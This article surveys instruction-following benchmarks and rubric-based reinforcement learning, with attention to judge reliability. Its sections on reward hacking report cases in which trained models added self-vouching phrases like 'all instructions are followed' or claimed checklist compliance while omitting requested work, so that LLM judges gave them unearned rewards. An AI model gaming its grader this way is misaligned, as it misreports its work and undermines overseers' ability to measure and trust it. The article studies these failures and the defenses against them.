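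The ComplexIF ranking may also understate how well the open models perform. Xu and colleagues ran the closed models with reasoning on and the open models with it off, except for GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be turned off. In a separate test on the program-checked set, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3 to 37.6 percent but made its responses several times longer.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the checklists under all three judges, so favouring its own responses as a judge can't explain its lead. But it had a different advantage. It also wrote the checklists, and Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if Claude met every item in at least one of eight attempts. The test therefore leaves out conversations where Claude never met every item, even if another model could have.

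## Passing the check without doing what was asked

A response can pass the check, meaning that the grader answers yes. It can satisfy the constraint, meaning that it has the tone, style or content the user wanted. And it can do the underlying task well, as a museum card does if visitors learn from it why the moon changes shape. None of these guarantees the others. Suppose the curator asks only for a cheerful card about the moon's phases:

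| Response | Passes the check? | Cheerful? | Explains the phases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is your cheerful card! Lunar phases result from the changing angle between the sun, the earth and the moon." | Yes, if the judge believes the label | No | Yes |
| "The moon is a tease. The sun always lights half of it, but on its way round us it shows us more of that half, then less." | No, if the judge expects exclamation marks | Yes | Yes |
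| "Hooray! The earth's shadow takes a bite out of the moon each night, and then the moon grows back!" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The sun lights half of the moon. As the moon orbits the earth, we see more or less of the lit half." | No | No | Yes |

Only a separate check on accuracy would catch the mistake about the earth's shadow.

### Copying the constraint

Benchmark builders often have a model read an existing article and list requirements that the article meets. This method, called back-translation, guarantees that at least one response can satisfy the whole list, but it can also turn a sentence of the article into a constraint. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news story about student walkouts in Alaska. From this story, a model derived the constraint to name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer, which a response can pass by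 repeating the name. When the model had to find constraints that two similar articles both met, it asked instead for an account of how student or community groups organized the protests, which leaves the writer more to work out.

To see how deeply a response follows its constraints, Sharma and colleagues grade it twice. Nine models wrote articles of about 500 words, each with 39 constraints. GPT-4.1 Mini then cut each article to a quarter of its length, and two judges checked the summary against the same constraints. A requirement that shapes the whole article should survive the cut, while one that the model tacked on in a single sentence probably won't. These are the percentages for news articles with constraints from a single source:

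| Model | Met in the full article | Met in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.0 | 30.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 met far more constraints than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the full articles, but no more of them survived in the summaries. Across all nine models, 28.4 percent of the constraints met in news articles survived, compared with 63.1 percent of those met in blog posts.

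Much of this loss comes from length, because 125 words leave little room for 39 requirements. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking two models to write 125-word articles directly. GPT-5 Mini met 37.1 percent of the news constraints in these short articles, compared with 29.3 percent in its summaries and 78.8 percent in its full articles, so length accounts for most of its drop. The evidence of superficial compliance is stronger for Llama-3 8B, which met 21.2 percent in short articles but only 6.5 percent in summaries. Some constraints, such as naming the organizer, also need only one mention in a good article, and a good summary may leave that mention out.

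The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. The two judges gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.5's full news articles, passing 89.3 and 89.9 percent of the constraints. They differed more on the summaries, where Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge passed 24.2 percent and GPT-5 Nano passed 7.5 percent.

A model can satisfy constraints it has never seen. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote articles from the main task alone, and they met 53 to 61 percent of the constraints drawn from two articles and 19 to 30 percent of those drawn from one. Sharma and colleagues replaced these constraints with harder ones. Without that step, a model would have received credit for following instructions just by writing an ordinary article.

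### Solving the task until a constraint is added

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures how often models fail a task because of constraints that should cost them nothing. The researchers first gave 21 models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and kept the ones each model solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, on its length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with the five constraints added. The model could have met all of them by repeating its first answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models still solved:

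| Model | Mathematics | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |

In another test, eight models had to include between one and sixteen keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. They met over 94 percent of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84 percent of the problems. Checking only the keywords would have missed those failures.

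These figures overstate the harm somewhat. The researchers kept only problems that a model had solved, so any change to the prompt could lower the score but not raise it. As a control, they gave six models a longer paraphrase of each mathematics problem without constraints. The models solved 94.6 percent of these problems on average, compared with 89.4 percent with the constraints. About half of the loss therefore occurred with rewording alone, although the paper calls that part negligible.

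The grading program also made mistakes. It rejected some correct solutions because the model had left out a unit or changed the format. A user might well have accepted those answers.

Soft constraints hurt problem-solving less than hard ones did. The smaller models, when given only one constraint, still solved 82 to 85 percent of the problems if it concerned style, method or structure, and about 77 percent if it concerned length or keywords. The difference was largest in programming, where the models still solved 83 percent of the problems with a style constraint but 70 percent with a required keyword.

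Small restrictions can also make open-ended answers worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or a common word. The models' answers lost 14 to 48 percent of their comprehensiveness when a grader compared them in pairs with unrestricted answers.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* tries to separate accuracy, meaning whether the core output is right, from compliance with rules about format, style or structure. Its benchmark has 4,000 prompts, with an average of 10.5 constraints each. The prompts combine four writing tasks, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, with eight products. They all draw from the same 21 constraints, so a model's compliance score depends less on its skill in any one subject.

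The benchmark doesn't grade the task itself, so an email could meet every constraint without making anyone want the product. Two of the 21 constraints do overlap with the task, because they ask for correct product features and a clear purpose, which any good marketing email needs.

### Grades as training rewards

Mismatches between the check and the request matter more once developers train on the grades. In the most common method, the model writes several responses to the same request, and graders give each one a reward. If Rᵢ is the reward for response i, the training signal is

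Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive signal more likely and the others less likely. If a response got its high reward through a judge's mistake, training reinforces whatever in the response caused the mistake. The reward then goes up while the quality it was supposed to measure doesn't, which researchers call reward hacking.

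The reward also depends on how developers combine the verdicts. In *LSRIF*, Ren and colleagues average the verdicts on parallel constraints. For sequential constraints, they halve the credit for later steps after each failure. For conditional constraints, they count only the branch that applies.

One of their examples requires three steps in order, adds two constraints if the article is about finance, and sets a rule about commas. The response skips the first step, which is to output exactly "READY", but completes the other two, so the sequence scores (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. The article is about finance, and the response meets both finance constraints, which scores 1. It breaks the comma rule, which scores 0. The final reward is the average of these three scores, 0.44.

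A plain average over the six constraints that apply would give 0.67. The score also depends on where in the sequence the mistakes occur. A response that printed "READY" and skipped the last step would score 0.67 for the sequence alone, twice as much for the same number of mistakes.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the halving penalty. Its CFBench score rose from 47 to 54 percent with the penalty and to 49 percent without it. They compared four penalties on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the 54 may be slightly too high if they used that comparison to choose the penalty.

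#### What the reward model can see

Ren and colleagues trained their reward model for soft constraints from Qwen2.5-7B. To test it, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer 600 requests with three soft constraints each. Three people judged whether each response met each constraint, and their majority votes gave 1,800 labels. The reward model had a precision of 0.87, so about 13 of every 100 passes it gave were wrong. Its recall was 0.84, so it recognized 84 percent of the satisfied constraints. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86.

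This is good agreement, but it was measured on responses from a model that had not trained against this reward model. Training favours responses with high rewards, so responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly can become common, even if they are rare in ordinary text. The reward model also receives only the response and the constraint, so it can assess whether a card is cheerful, but not whether the user asked for a card about the moon.

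### Responses that vouch for themselves

The simplest known exploit is to claim compliance in the response itself. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on checklists, with a reward of 1 if a response met every item and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model began adding phrases such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

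They trained the judge on checklists that people had filled in, which raised its F1 score against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two items to every checklist, to check that the response was free of oddities such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence was complete. They report that these changes solved the problem, and that the self-praise and overlong responses came back when they removed the two items. They give examples rather than counts, so it is hard to know how often the exploit survived. The new items also target only exploits that someone had already noticed.

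*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes the same exploit in requests for derivations and explanations. During training, the model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the checklist even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers searched for such claims and had a judge regrade those responses under stricter rules. The judge had to quote the text that supported each verdict, and the response lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. After 600 training steps, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2 percent of requests, so the checklist scores for those requests could not be used to separate good responses from bad ones.

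Requiring a judge to quote from the response should work well for derivations, because if the derivation is missing, there is nothing to quote. It may help less with tone, because the judge can quote one cheerful line from an otherwise flat response.

#### A correct judge with an incomplete checklist

Better judges solve only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses strong judges to compare a model before and after training. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, but similar judges comparing overall quality without it preferred the original. Training can improve everything a checklist covers while making responses less precise, less relevant or more long-winded. On the museum card, a model could learn to satisfy the checks on tone and reading level by adding jokes and definitions, making the card too long to hold a child's attention.

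Other researchers change the checklist to make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the checklist before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some items at each training step, so the list keeps changing during training.

### Do small judges give better rewards?

*TinyJudge* suggests that training on soft constraints can be less useful than training on hard ones. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard constraints graded by a program, on soft constraints graded by the much larger Qwen3-32B, or on both. The model trained only on soft constraints got higher rewards during training but did worse on the tests.

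| Training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 44 |
| Hard constraints only | 80.8 | 49 |
| Soft constraints only | 77.8 | 47 |
| Both | 78.4 | 51 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting the judge's biases. That is plausible, but the rewards for soft and hard constraints come from different constraints and different graders, so the soft-constraint rewards may have been easier to earn. The result on IFEval is unsurprising because IFEval contains only hard constraints. On CFBench, which mixes the two kinds, the gap is only 2 points, and training on both did best. On both tests, training on soft constraints alone still beat no training.

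The judge, Qwen3-32B, was unreliable. Human experts confirmed 74.5 percent of the passes it gave to soft constraints when it judged a whole list at once, and 83.5 percent when it judged one constraint at a time. Zeng and colleagues therefore replaced it with three models of about 0.6 billion parameters each, which judge style, structure and semantic content separately. They chose these types because training on any one of them had raised the CFBench score to 49 or 50 percent, compared with 47 percent for training on all seven types of soft constraint together. They trained each model on verdicts from Gemini 3 Pro.

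With these judges, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54 percent on CFBench, compared with 49 percent when Qwen3-32B judged the same three types. Training took 8.1 hours in total instead of 23.4. The model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge and writing tests fell only slightly, by at most 1.3 points on the first two.

Zeng and colleagues also report that the small judges were more precise than the large one. The 0.6-billion-parameter versions reached 85.2 percent and a set of 4-billion-parameter versions reached 91.3 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. But the reference labels came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was also used to train the small judges, so the comparison measures how closely they match that model, including its mistakes. The improved CFBench results are stronger evidence that the small judges helped.

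### Rewarding the right words

A single reward for a whole response doesn't show the model which words affected it. *Rubrics to Tokens* adds a second model that estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint. If a response breaks a ban on the word "ride", for example, the penalty falls mostly on "ride" and the words around it. The method adds this signal to the ordinary reward for the whole response, at half the weight. On average, the share of requests in which the trained models met every constraint was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the best ordinary reward, and the share of individual constraints they met was 1.64 points higher.

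The method suits a forbidden word or a required claim better than tone, because a quality like cheerfulness can depend on the whole text. If the second model marks every token as equally relevant, the signal cancels out, because the method compares each token with the average for its response. If it marks only words like "wonderful", training may teach the model to add such words. The paper's examples cover capital letters, an opening phrase, a forbidden word and a factual claim, so they don't show what happens with tone.

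### How much of the gain is real?

All four projects report better scores after training. The first three in this table trained Qwen2.5-7B, and the fourth, by He and colleagues, trained Llama 4 Maverick. The papers calculate IFEval scores in slightly different ways, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves.

| Study | Judge of soft constraints in training | IFEval, checked by program | Test graded by a judge |
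|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Trained version of Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 to 79.7 | CFBench: 47 to 54 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Three small models taught by Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 to 82.8 | CFBench: 44 to 54 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 to 81.2 | AdvancedIF: 29.5 to 33.7 |
| He and colleagues | Trained version of Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9 to 90.0 | AdvancedIF: 51.4 to 58.1 |

A program grades IFEval, so the gains there can't come from exploiting a judge's mistakes. But IFEval tests only hard constraints, so those gains don't show that the models got better at tone or style. The evidence for that comes from CFBench and AdvancedIF, whose judges may make the same mistakes as the judge used in training.

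Training could raise a model's score without making it satisfy more soft constraints. Suppose a model satisfies 70 percent of its constraints, and the test judge passes all of those and a fifth of the violations. The score is 76 percent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the model still satisfies 70 percent after training but has learned to disguise its violations, so that the judge passes two fifths of them, the score rises to 82 percent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4).

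He and colleagues reduced this risk by testing with a different judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. It agreed with human labels about as well as their training judge did, with an F1 score of 0.723, so it still makes many mistakes, some of which may be the same as the training judge's. Surge AI supplied both the human labels for the training judge and the test's requests and checklists. The model may therefore have learned what Surge's annotators count as a good response, which is useful only to the extent that other users agree with them.

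The gains are too large and too consistent across different tests to be entirely illusory. Hard and soft constraints also share some skills, such as keeping track of the whole request, so part of the improvement on IFEval may well carry over to soft constraints. It is unclear how much of the gain on soft constraints would remain under human graders, because the judged scores in all four cases come from language models.

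*Rubric Dropout* offers a partial test that would be easy to add. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar requests. The researchers track the share of checks that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. If that share grows, it suggests the model is learning to satisfy the training judge without doing what was asked. A share that stays low doesn't rule this out, because both judges could be making the same mistake. Detecting that would require people to read responses from before and after training without knowing which is which.
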